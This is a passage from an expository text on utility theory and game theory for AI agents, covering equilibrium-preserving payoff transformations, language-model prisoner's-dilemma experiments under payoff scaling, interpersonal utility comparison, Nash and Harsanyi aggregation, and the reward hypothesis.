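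Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that, in general, only changes of these two kinds and their combinations are safe. The theorem fixes a number of players, at least two, and gives each a fixed, finite number of strategies, also at least two. A transformation consists of one function from real numbers to real numbers for every player and every cell, which we apply to that player's payoff in that cell. The functions can differ from cell to cell and need not be continuous. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

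- The transformation preserves the set of Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, in every game of this size.
- For each player, it preserves the best replies to whatever the others do, in every game of this size.
- It replaces each player's payoff u with αu + c, where α is positive and the same in every cell for that player, and c can depend on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own.

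To get from the first condition to the second, Tewolde considers games in which all players but one receive constant payoffs. An outcome is then an equilibrium exactly when the remaining player plays a best reply, so a transformation that preserves equilibria must also preserve best replies. The transformation's functions cannot depend on the player's own strategy, because the player would then switch to strategies whose functions give higher payoffs. Finally, the functions must be strictly increasing and turn equal steps in payoff into equal steps, so their graphs must be straight lines.

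The condition "in every game" is essential. In the prisoner's dilemma, any renumbering that keeps the order of the payoffs also keeps the equilibrium, because defecting still dominates. Such a renumbering can change the mixed equilibrium of another game, as it does in the corridor, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem also excludes transformations that add players or strategies. Tewolde cites a 2008 proof by Ye Du that deciding whether two particular games have the same equilibria is computationally hard.

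The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows only one constant b for each agent, while this theorem allows a different c for each combination of actions the other players might take. So we can infer less about an agent from a game's equilibria than from the agent's choices between lotteries.

### Why models of interacting AI systems start from utilities

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, survey systems in which several language models negotiate, compete or divide up work. They hold that we can model any such interaction as a game by encoding each agent's objectives as a real-valued payoff for every combination of actions.

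This representation is compact. Four numbers fix an agent's preferences between all of the infinitely many lotteries over the four corridor outcomes. But the matrix grows quickly, since ten agents with two actions each need 10,240 payoffs. Nobody could write out the matrix for language models, whose possible actions include every text they could send. A short formula, such as minus the number of minutes lost, can still give the payoffs.

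Real-valued utilities also let us apply Nash's theorem. The usual proof relies on expected utility changing continuously with the probabilities, and on any mixture of two equally good replies being as good as either one. The proof can fail for an agent that violates the independence axiom, because such an agent may strictly prefer either of two equally good actions to a coin toss between them.

The most practical reason for designers is probably that they can write the objective down and calculate how to change it. Suppose the building's owner wants two linear robots both to yield. Going alone is 0.1 better for a robot than both yielding, so any penalty above 0.1 for going is enough. Hao and colleagues generalise this calculation. They define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could gain by departing from a joint plan on its own, and they treat design as keeping these gains small while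 improving the result for the whole system.

Recent language models behave much as this theory predicts when told what to maximise. Tewolde and colleagues instructed six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma. In games played once with no chance to make agreements, the newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%, the average payoff rose from 7% to 80% when the players could first agree on contracts that gave them points for particular actions. Contracts change the payoffs, so this is good evidence that the payoffs influenced the models' choices, but it doesn't show what preferences the models would have without the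 instruction.

### When one number per outcome is not enough

An agent with incomplete preferences can still play a game. We only need to define an equilibrium as a pair of actions where neither agent strictly prefers the result of changing its own action. For example, the earlier robot had not decided whether to ignore the other robot's delay or count it equally with its own. It prefers waiting 3 minutes to a jam, so it yields if the other robot goes. If the other robot yields, it has a preferential gap between going and yielding.

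Suppose both robots are undecided in this way. The two cells in which one robot goes and the other yields are still equilibria, and both yielding is now one too, because neither robot strictly prefers to go. Only the first two would be equilibria if both robots ignored each other's delays, and only the third would be if both counted the two delays equally, because yielding would then dominate. The undecided robots therefore have every equilibrium that either way of deciding would produce. This prediction is weaker, but it seems more honest than picking a weight for the robots. A slightly shorter standoff would not change the prediction, though it would if the robots were merely indifferent.

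So game theory does not need utility functions, even to prove that equilibria exist. In 1975 the economists Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that equilibria exist even for agents whose preferences are neither complete nor transitive, provided those preferences meet certain continuity and convexity conditions.

Strict priorities violate the continuity condition, and they can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose a robot can speed or drive slowly, and an inspector can check its speed or not. Speeding saves a minute. The robot's first priority is to minimise its chance of being caught, and it considers time only when both options carry the same chance. The inspector wants to check if the robot speeds and to save the effort if it doesn't.

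If there is any chance of a check, the robot drives slowly, but then the inspector never checks. If the inspector never checks, the robot speeds, and then the inspector always checks. Randomising doesn't help, because no probability of a check makes the robot indifferent.

If we replace the strict priority with a large penalty for being caught, say 100 minutes, the game has an equilibrium. The inspector checks 1% of the time, which makes the robot indifferent, and the robot speeds just often enough to make the inspector indifferent too. A penalty of a million minutes also gives an equilibrium, with one check in a million. A modeller who wants Nash's theorem to apply therefore has a reason to use a finite weight, whether or not the agent really has one.

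### Multiplying the payoffs shown to language models

If the numbers in a prompt are a model's utilities, multiplying them all by 10 should not affect what the model does. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with the actions called Option A and Option B. The experimenters multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran 40 games in each setting.

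Huynh and colleagues report that GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a weak and inconsistent pattern, and in Vietnamese at the smallest scale it seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them. They also say that the smallest scale consistently led to higher penalties across the models, which is hard to reconcile with their result for Mistral Large.

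The paper is inconsistent about which option is cooperation, and the direction of every result depends on it. In its matrix, each player gets 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 10. Huynh and colleagues call these numbers payoffs and order them as rewards, with 10 as the temptation to defect. On that reading, B dominates A, so B is defection. But they also call A defection, which is right only if the numbers are penalties, as they call them in their results. The printed matrix for the smallest scale also swaps the 0 and the 1. With those numbers, the dominant action would lead to the better joint result, and there would be no dilemma. This is probably a misprint, since the paper states that the order is the same at every scale.

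Several of the same researchers ran a much larger test on newer models in 2026. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, state clearly that the numbers are penalties and that B is cooperation:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A (defects) | 6 | 0 |
| Chooses B (cooperates) | 10 | 2 |

Five models each played ten-round games against themselves, in five languages and at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000, for a total of 200,000 decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated at three of the scales, and the gap in percentage points between its highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

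| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 45 | 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 58 | 65 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 77 | 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 42 | 41 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 81 | 87 | 64 |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain even the smallest of these gaps. When Han and colleagues repeated four of the Gemini conditions, cooperation differed from the first run by at most 4 points. Average cooperation across the models varies by only 15 points, because some models cooperate more as the numbers grow and others cooperate less. Three of the five models each vary by more than that.

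Scale also changed the effect of instructions. Each prompt described the agent as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. Claude and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok did not. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. Han and colleagues suggest that because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect may be one who cooperates with the police.

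### What a scale effect implies

These results don't show that the models lack utility functions. As Han and colleagues point out, the prediction of no effect assumes that an agent cares only about the penalties and not about how the numbers look on the page. An agent with other concerns can have ordinary preferences and still respond to scale.

Suppose an agent plays one round with the penalties multiplied by λ, and its utility is the negative of its penalty, plus a fixed bonus b if it cooperates. Cooperating adds 2λ to its penalty if the other player cooperates and 4λ if the other player defects. If b = 0.05, the agent always cooperates when λ = 0.01, because the extra penalty is at most 0.04, and always defects when λ = 1, because the extra penalty is at least 2. Changing λ changes the game because it scales the penalty but not the bonus.

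This simple agent cooperates less as the scale rises. Qwen did too, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more. A fixed dislike of cooperating that matters less as the penalties grow could explain those two models, if they also expected cooperation to benefit them over ten rounds. It is harder to explain why Grok cooperated 91% of the time at a scale of 2, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. The way models represent small numbers may also contribute, since much of the change occurs at scales of 1 or below. But writing the same number with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by only about 1 percentage point. Han and colleagues conclude that their experiment cannot separate the possible causes.

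GPT-4o, an older model, was much more stable at larger amounts. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested it in six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The model's average rates for three decisions were 0.95, 0.96 and 0.08 when a point was worth $50, and 0.95, 0.97 and 0.04 when a point was worth $5,000. The differences from the scaling experiments could come from the model, the use of dollars or the absence of very small numbers.

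Experimenters therefore cannot assume that the numbers they put in a prompt are the model's utilities, and a cooperation rate measured at one scale may not hold at another. A similar test changes the story but keeps the payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) calls two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if they have the same actions and payoffs apart from the names. This is the relabelling we used to count the 78 games. The paper compares how often a model chooses each action under payoff-equivalent descriptions.

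A model could pass such tests without using the payoffs. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a base model, one without further training on the task, recalls memorised actions for games with familiar names. A model that defects because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma will defect at every scale, whatever the payoffs are.

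## Comparing and adding the two agents' utilities

Adding the two utilities in each cell of a payoff matrix doesn't establish which outcome is better for the pair, because the totals depend on the scale chosen for each agent. In the corridor, two linear robots have utilities of 0.9 each if both yield, a total of 1.8. If one goes alone, their utilities are 1 and 0.7, a total of 1.7. Both yielding has the higher total on these scales, but each robot's utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply robot i's by 10 without changing any of its preferences.

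| Outcome | Total, linear robots | Total, i's utilities × 10 | Total, ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ (i goes alone) | 1.7 | 10.7 | 6 |
| ω₂ (both yield) | 1.8 | 9.9 | 6 |
| ω₃ (j goes alone) | 1.7 | 8 | 6 |
| ω₄ (both go) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total is now largest when i goes alone. If we use the ranks instead, the first three outcomes tie.

Textbooks often add ranks anyway. Wooldridge and colleagues define the social welfare of an outcome as the sum of the agents' utilities, and tell students to think of it as the total amount of money in the system, although they warn elsewhere that utility is not money. For chicken, with payoffs from 1 to 4, they conclude that every outcome except the crash maximises social welfare. They also say mutual cooperation maximises it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the total is 6, compared with 5 if one player defects alone. If we multiply i's payoffs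 by 10, the total becomes 33 for mutual cooperation and 41 when i defects alone.

Adding ranks counts every step between neighbouring outcomes equally. This makes it a reasonable voting rule, but it doesn't measure the agents' total benefit.

### Differences and levels

When the robots move from both yielding to i going alone, i gains 0.1 and j loses 0.2. With i's utilities on the larger scale, i gains 1 and j still loses 0.2. The robots' preferences don't determine which comparison is right. Similarly, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* notes that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

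*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparing differences in utility from comparing levels. Ranking outcomes by total utility requires only that differences be comparable. Adding 1 to all of i's utilities raises every total by 1 and leaves the best outcome the same. A rule that favours the worse-off agent, as John Rawls's theory of justice does, requires comparable levels. With the original utilities, this rule selects the outcome in which both robots yield, because the lower utility there is 0.9. After we add 1 to i's utilities, j is the worse-off robot in every outcome, and the rule selects the outcome in which j goes alone.

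Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense between people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Harsanyi replies that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thinks the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics. We know these laws poorly, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but a wrong comparison is still meaningful. He admits that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it. His argument is harder to apply to two robots with different software, since there may be no common laws that determine their utilities.

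### Zero-sum games and strict competition

The textbook section *Multiagent Framework* defines a game as zero-sum if the players' utilities add up to zero in every cell. Whether a game meets this definition also depends on the utility scales. The forum post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* illustrates this with matching pennies. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the total is always 1, and subtracting ½ from every payoff makes it 0. If we instead multiply Alice's original payoffs by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when she loses. The players' preferences are the same in all three versions.

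The corresponding property that doesn't depend on the scales is strict competition. A game is strictly competitive if, whenever one player prefers one pair of strategies to another, the other player has the opposite preference. The strategies have to include mixed ones. For example, suppose two robots share 10 minutes at a charger, and their choices determine who gets them:

| | j picks left | j picks right |
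|---|---|---|
| i picks top | i gets 10 minutes | j gets 10 minutes |
| i picks bottom | 5 minutes each | 5 minutes each |

Suppose each robot has utility 1 for 10 minutes, 0.9 for 5 and 0 for none. The minutes always add up to 10, so the robots rank the cells in opposite orders. But if i picks top and j tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Both would prefer 5 minutes each, so the game is not strictly competitive.

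In 2009, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that if a finite game is strictly competitive over mixed strategies, then

uⱼ = −λuᵢ + μ

where λ is positive and both constants are the same in every cell. We can then subtract μ from j's utilities and divide them by λ to get a zero-sum game. The converse is easy, so a game is strictly competitive exactly when some choice of scales makes it zero-sum.

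Robert Aumann had stated this result in 1987, but Adler and colleagues could not find a proof. The result would follow from the uniqueness of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if the players had opposite preferences over all lotteries on the cells. But players who randomise independently can produce only some of these lotteries. The corridor robots, for instance, can't produce an even chance of ω₁ and ω₃ without also risking the other two outcomes.

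One of the two proofs starts by letting A be i's payoffs and B be j's payoffs with the signs reversed, so that A and B rank all pairs of strategies in the same order.

1. A and B have their largest values in the same cells, and likewise their smallest. If all the cells are equal, the result is immediate. Otherwise, rescale both so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Suppose A and B still differ. Choose a cell where the gap between them is largest, and call the gap D.
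3. The players can mix their strategies so that their chance of reaching a cell worth 1 rises gradually from 0 to 1, starting from a cell worth 0. Some mixture on the way has the same value under A as the chosen cell.
4. Since A and B rank strategies in the same order, the mixture also has the same value under B as the chosen cell. So the average gap over the mixture is D.
5. But the mixture gives some probability to a cell worth 1 under both A and B, where the gap is 0. Since no gap is larger than D in size, the average must be smaller than D in size, which is a contradiction. ∎

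*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the theorem to games with infinitely many actions, as long as each player's strategy set is convex and payoffs are linear in each player's strategy.

The theorem doesn't make the players' utilities comparable. We can choose scales on which Alice wins 1 whenever Bob loses 1, but this doesn't show that she cares about the result as much as he does.

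We also can't tell from equilibrium play whether two players' interests are opposed, because some changes in payoffs don't change the equilibria. For example, the slides' prisoner's dilemma has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game in which each player gets 1 for defecting and loses 1 if the other defects.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Pareto efficiency requires no comparison between the robots, but it rules out only the jam. Arrow proved that it is hard to go further using only orderings. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises his theorem, with three or more outcomes, no rule for combining every possible set of individual orderings into a social ordering can satisfy all of these conditions:

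- if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society;
- society's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how individuals rank those two;
- no individual is a dictator.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used more information. Besides each bargainer's cardinal utilities, his theory requires a disagreement point, which is what happens if the two don't cooperate. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be their utilities for that outcome. Nash's solution is the available agreement, possibly a lottery, that maximises the product of their gains:

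(uᵢ − dᵢ)(uⱼ − dⱼ)

Suppose the corridor robots jam if they can't agree, so dᵢ and dⱼ are both 0. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both yield and 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 if one goes alone, and no lottery gives a higher product than 0.81. Multiplying i's utilities by 10 changes the products to 8.1 and 7, so both yielding is still best. Adding a constant to i's utilities doesn't change the products, because the constant is also added to dᵢ and cancels when dᵢ is subtracted.

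Nash derived the product from three conditions on the solution, together with the requirement that it not depend on the choice of scales:

- no available agreement is better for both bargainers;
- if the available agreements are symmetric, the bargainers gain equally on the symmetric scales;
- if we remove agreements other than the solution, the solution stays the same.

The corridor example shows how the conditions lead to the product. If we divide both robots' utilities by 0.9, both yielding gives each robot 1, while going alone gives 1.11 to one and 0.78 to the other, a total of 1.89. No agreement gives a total above 2, so we can add imaginary agreements to make a symmetric set that contains all the real ones and still has no total above 2. In that larger set, an efficient and equal solution must give each robot 1, which both yielding does. By the third condition, both yielding remains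 the solution when we remove the imaginary agreements. The argument works in general because if any agreement had a total above 2, mixing a little of it with the agreement at (1, 1) would give a product above 1.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product, 60, is the highest of any trade. If we multiply Jack's utilities by 20, the same trade still has the highest product, but the sum of the gains is now highest if Bill gives Jack everything he owns and gets nothing back.

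The solution needs cardinal utilities but doesn't compare them between bargainers. Suppose each robot's utilities for going alone, both yielding, yielding alone and a jam were 1, 0.5, 0.45 and 0. Each robot ranks the outcomes as before, but the product of their utilities when both yield is only 0.25. The best agreement is now a coin toss to decide who goes, which gives each robot an expected utility of 0.725, for a product of about 0.53. The solution also violates Arrow's second condition, because society's ranking of two outcomes depends on the utilities of a third, the disagreement point.

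That point is hard to identify in the corridor. Nash restricted his paper to cases where neither person can affect the other without consent, but either robot can go without the other's agreement. If j were certain to go when talks failed, it would get its best outcome without an agreement, so i would have nothing to offer it.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's conditions with a different set of four, and again only one solution satisfies them. It gives both bargainers the same fraction of the most each could gain and, like Nash's solution, doesn't depend on the choice of scales. Suppose i is a linear robot and j is a deadline robot, with a jam as the disagreement point. In Nash's solution both yield, which gives i 0.9 and j 0.95. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.906 by having i go alone about 6% of the time.

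### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose the building's owner ranks lotteries over what happens in the corridor. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published a theorem that applies to this case. It assumes that the owner and both robots satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the owner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both robots are. The owner's utility function must then have the form

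W = auᵢ + buⱼ + c

The weights a and b are positive if the owner also prefers any lottery that is better for one robot and no worse for the other.

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which later authors repaired. The main idea is that the owner's expected utility depends only on the robots' two expected utilities, because the owner is indifferent whenever both robots are. Mixing two lotteries averages the robots' expected utilities and the owner's in the same proportions, so the owner's expected utility must be a linear function of the robots', plus a constant.

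The owner can't instead multiply the robots' utilities for each outcome and maximise the expected product, because this can mean choosing a lottery that both robots like less. A coin toss between ω₁ and ω₃ has an expected product of 0.7, while a 90% chance that both yield, with a jam otherwise, has an expected product of 0.729. The owner would choose the second lottery, even though the first gives each robot an expected utility of 0.85 instead of 0.81.

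If the owner instead multiplies the robots' expected utilities, the coin toss scores 0.85² = 0.7225, more than the 0.7 for either ω₁ or ω₃. The owner is then indifferent between the two certain outcomes but prefers tossing a coin between them, which violates independence. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that such a preference can be reasonable, because a coin toss gives both parties a fair chance. If he is right, the theorem's independence condition is too strong a requirement on the owner's preferences.

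The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply i's utilities by 10, we must divide a by 10 to represent the same owner's preferences, so giving each robot a weight of 1 doesn't by itself mean treating them equally. With the linear robots' original utilities, the owner wants both to yield if a/b is between ½ and 2, i to go alone if a/b is above 2, and j to go alone if a/b is below ½. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that no version of the theorem could guarantee equal weights without giving the scales of individual utilities a cardinal meaning.

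An owner can get the weights from elsewhere, such as the value of what each robot is carrying. Wooldridge and colleagues say that maximising social welfare may be appropriate when the whole system has one owner. This seems right, but the sum then reflects the owner's priorities, and we need a further argument to treat it as a measure of the robots' combined good.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when individuals have their own subjective probabilities. Both robots might favour a plan that depends on the lift, but only because they disagree about whether the lift is working.

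### Sen's objection

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure well-being.

Suppose there are two commuters like the one who said that cutting a delay from 10 minutes to 3 was as big an improvement as cutting it from 3 to none, but whose standard gamble gave a 3-minute delay a utility of 0.7. We can either delay both by 3 minutes or delay one by 10 and the other not at all. The totals of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are 1.4 and 1, so delaying both is better by Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. If well-being follows their judgments about improvements, a 3-minute delay is worth 0.5 and both options total 1, so a utilitarian would be indifferent.

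In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) explains that this criticism treats von Neumann–Morgenstern theory as ordinal. Expected utility is only one of many numerical representations of preferences over lotteries, and the axioms don't imply that differences in expected utility measure differences in well-being. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while refusing to use the word, and called this a "camouflage operation".

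Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so there was nothing for Harsanyi to confuse with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. On her view, he was entitled to make such a word precise and then ask whether utilitarianism was true. But she accepts the separate objection that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

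Greaves's reply is persuasive if people's judgments about the size of an improvement are vague. It is weaker for the commuter, who made a definite judgment that conflicts with the standard gamble. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) suggest that the debate was never settled on its merits, because economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

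### Giving every agent a range from 0 to 1

A common way to choose the weights is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. The linear robots' utilities already have this form, so the rule selects the outcome in which both robots yield.

The result depends on which outcomes we list, and an agent with more to lose counts for less in ordinary decisions. Suppose we add an accident in which i falls down the stairs and loses 100 minutes while j loses none. Robot i's utilities for delays of 0, 1 and 3 minutes become 1, 0.99 and 0.97, and j's stay the same. The totals are now 1.7 if i goes alone, 1.89 if both yield and 1.97 if j goes alone. Under the rule, i should therefore wait, although nobody's preferences have changed and even if the accident has no chance of happening.

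An agent can also gain by misreporting its utilities. Suppose the owner asks both robots for their utilities and chooses the outcome with the highest total, tossing a coin to break ties. If only i lies, reporting 1 for going alone and 0 for everything else, the totals are 1.7 for i going alone, 0.9 for both yielding and 1 for j going alone, so i gets its best outcome. If both robots lie in this way, i going alone ties with j going alone.

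| | j is honest | j exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| i is honest | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 1 |
| i exaggerates | 1, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.85 |

These are the robots' true expected utilities, with i's first. Exaggerating dominates honesty for each robot, but both would do better if both were honest than if both exaggerated, so the owner has turned a game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

Nash's product doesn't stop an agent from gaining by exaggerating. If i exaggerates and the other agent doesn't, going alone is the only outcome with a positive product, so i gets the outcome it wants. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, unless one agent is a dictator, no efficient method of normalising utilities is immune to lying.

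*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes giving every agent's utilities the same variance instead of the same range, and argues that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". A single extreme outcome then has less effect on the scale. But if we count every listed outcome equally, splitting one outcome into two versions can change the variance, even if the agent is indifferent between them.

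### Using a common unit

We could instead measure both agents' utilities in units of something they both value. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable if some change in the situation raises everyone's utility by the same fixed amount, wherever they start. That change serves as the unit. They prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's, must maximise the sum of utilities.

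However, different units can lead to different choices. In the corridor, we could use the change from a jam to both yielding as the unit. This change raises each linear robot's utility by 0.9, so the robots get equal weights and the sum favours both yielding. We could instead use the change from an even chance of ω₃ or a jam to i going alone, which raises i's utility by 0.65 and j's by 0.2. To treat these gains as equal, we must divide i's utilities by 0.65 and j's by 0.2, and the sum then favours j going alone.

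Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known methods differ only in their unit. For lotteries over money, the 0–1 rule uses a shift in probability from the worst prize to the best as its unit. Another unit leads to adding the logarithms of utilities, which gives the same ranking as Nash's product. They accept that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

Money is the most familiar unit. Nash thought it could stand in for utility when each person's utility rises roughly in proportion to money over the amounts at stake. Outside that range it can mislead, because an extra pound may matter much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose robot i's customers would pay £10 to save a minute and j's would pay £1. The total loss is £3 if i goes alone, £11 if both yield and £30 if j goes alone. By this measure, robot i should always go first, even if j's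 customers are patients who need medicine and can't afford to pay more. Customers can also exaggerate the amount if they only have to state it. Exaggerating costs them money if they have to pay what they state, but richer customers still have an advantage.

Counting minutes of delay doesn't favour the rich, but it doesn't account for deadlines. If i is a linear robot and j is a deadline robot, the total delay is 3 minutes whichever of them goes alone, but only j misses a lift by waiting.

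Caradonna and Raines give an example in which measuring losses in money reverses the choice between two tax reforms. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80% of its income on the first of two goods. Reform A raises the price of the first good, reform B raises the price of the second, and both bring in the same revenue. If we measure each household's loss in money at fixed reference prices, the losses add up to about 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B seems better. If the unit is instead a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the losses add up to about 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, and A is better.

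They call the total in money incoherent because no common unit could justify adding those numbers. The proportional unit meets their requirement, but using it assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is equally valuable to a rich household and a poor one, which is an ethical judgment.

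## Measuring an AI system's utilities and testing whether it has any

We chose the corridor robots' utilities ourselves. For a real AI system, a designer can write the utilities in as a reward function, someone can put them in a prompt, or a tester can infer them from the system's choices. Only the choices are evidence of what the system itself prefers, because a reward function records what the designer wanted and a prompt records what someone told the system to want. How good that evidence is depends on the test.

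### Rewards that a designer writes

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximize the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be described this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

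We can define outcomes as histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference relation over lotteries on histories. If this relation satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and we could set the reward for each step to the change in utility from that step. But that change may depend on everything that happened earlier, while a standard reward function depends only on the latest step.

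Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways for the history to continue after it. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, which depends only on t. All five axioms hold exactly when there are rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t) such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

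for every step t and history h, where the empty history has utility 0. Because this zero is fixed, we can multiply all the rewards by a positive number but can't add a constant to them. For example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per minute lost would make a robot prefer longer delays.

The linear robot meets the condition with a reward of −1 for each minute lost and no discounting. The deadline robot doesn't meet it if every minute of waiting looks the same to the robot. Adding a minute at the start of two delays multiplies the difference in utility between them by the discount factor γ, so each extra minute lowers utility by at most as much as the one before. A 3-minute delay can therefore lower utility by at most three times as much as a 1-minute delay, but for the deadline robot it lowers utility by 16 times as much (0.8 against 0.05). If the robot can see a clock, it can tell the minutes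 apart, and the designer can attach a large penalty to the minute in which it misses the lift.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a similar condition for rewards that we add up without discounting. It also points out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a prescribed action for each situation, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Like labelling each option with its full menu, this method can fit any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why a system behaves as it does.

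The other four axioms exclude some goals that designers might want. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function cannot encode values the designer regards as incomparable. The robot that had not decided how to weigh j's delay therefore has no reward function. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity. The robot that ignored risks of up to one in a million also violated independence.

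The theorem covers both the preferences of an agent and those of a designer, who may observe things the agent can't. In the designer's case, the reward represents the designer's preferences, and training may not produce a system that shares them.

Nor can we assume that numbers in a prompt are the system's utilities, as the payoff-scaling experiments showed.

### From choices to numbers

To infer utilities from choices, a tester usually takes these steps:

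1. List the outcomes and select pairs of them.
2. Ask the model which outcome in each pair it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Ask again with the two outcomes in the opposite order, and repeat.
3. Record how often each outcome wins.
4. Find the utilities that make these frequencies most likely, leaving out some of the pairs.
5. Check whether the utilities predict the choices in the pairs left out.

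Swapping the order of the outcomes matters because some models favour one position. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time across the two orders, which looks the same as indifference.

Step 4 needs a formula that connects utilities to frequencies, and the simplest is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that x beats y = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that x beats y are e^(u(x) − u(y)), so adding utility differences multiplies the odds. Suppose A beats B in 90% of trials and B beats C in 75%. Those odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 27 to 1, or in 96.4% of trials. If A beats C in only 60% of trials, no Bradley–Terry utilities fit all three pairs.

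The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed another formula in 1927. Each time the agent considers an outcome, its utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that x beats y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If all the variances are equal, the same two frequencies lead to a prediction of 97.5% for A over C.

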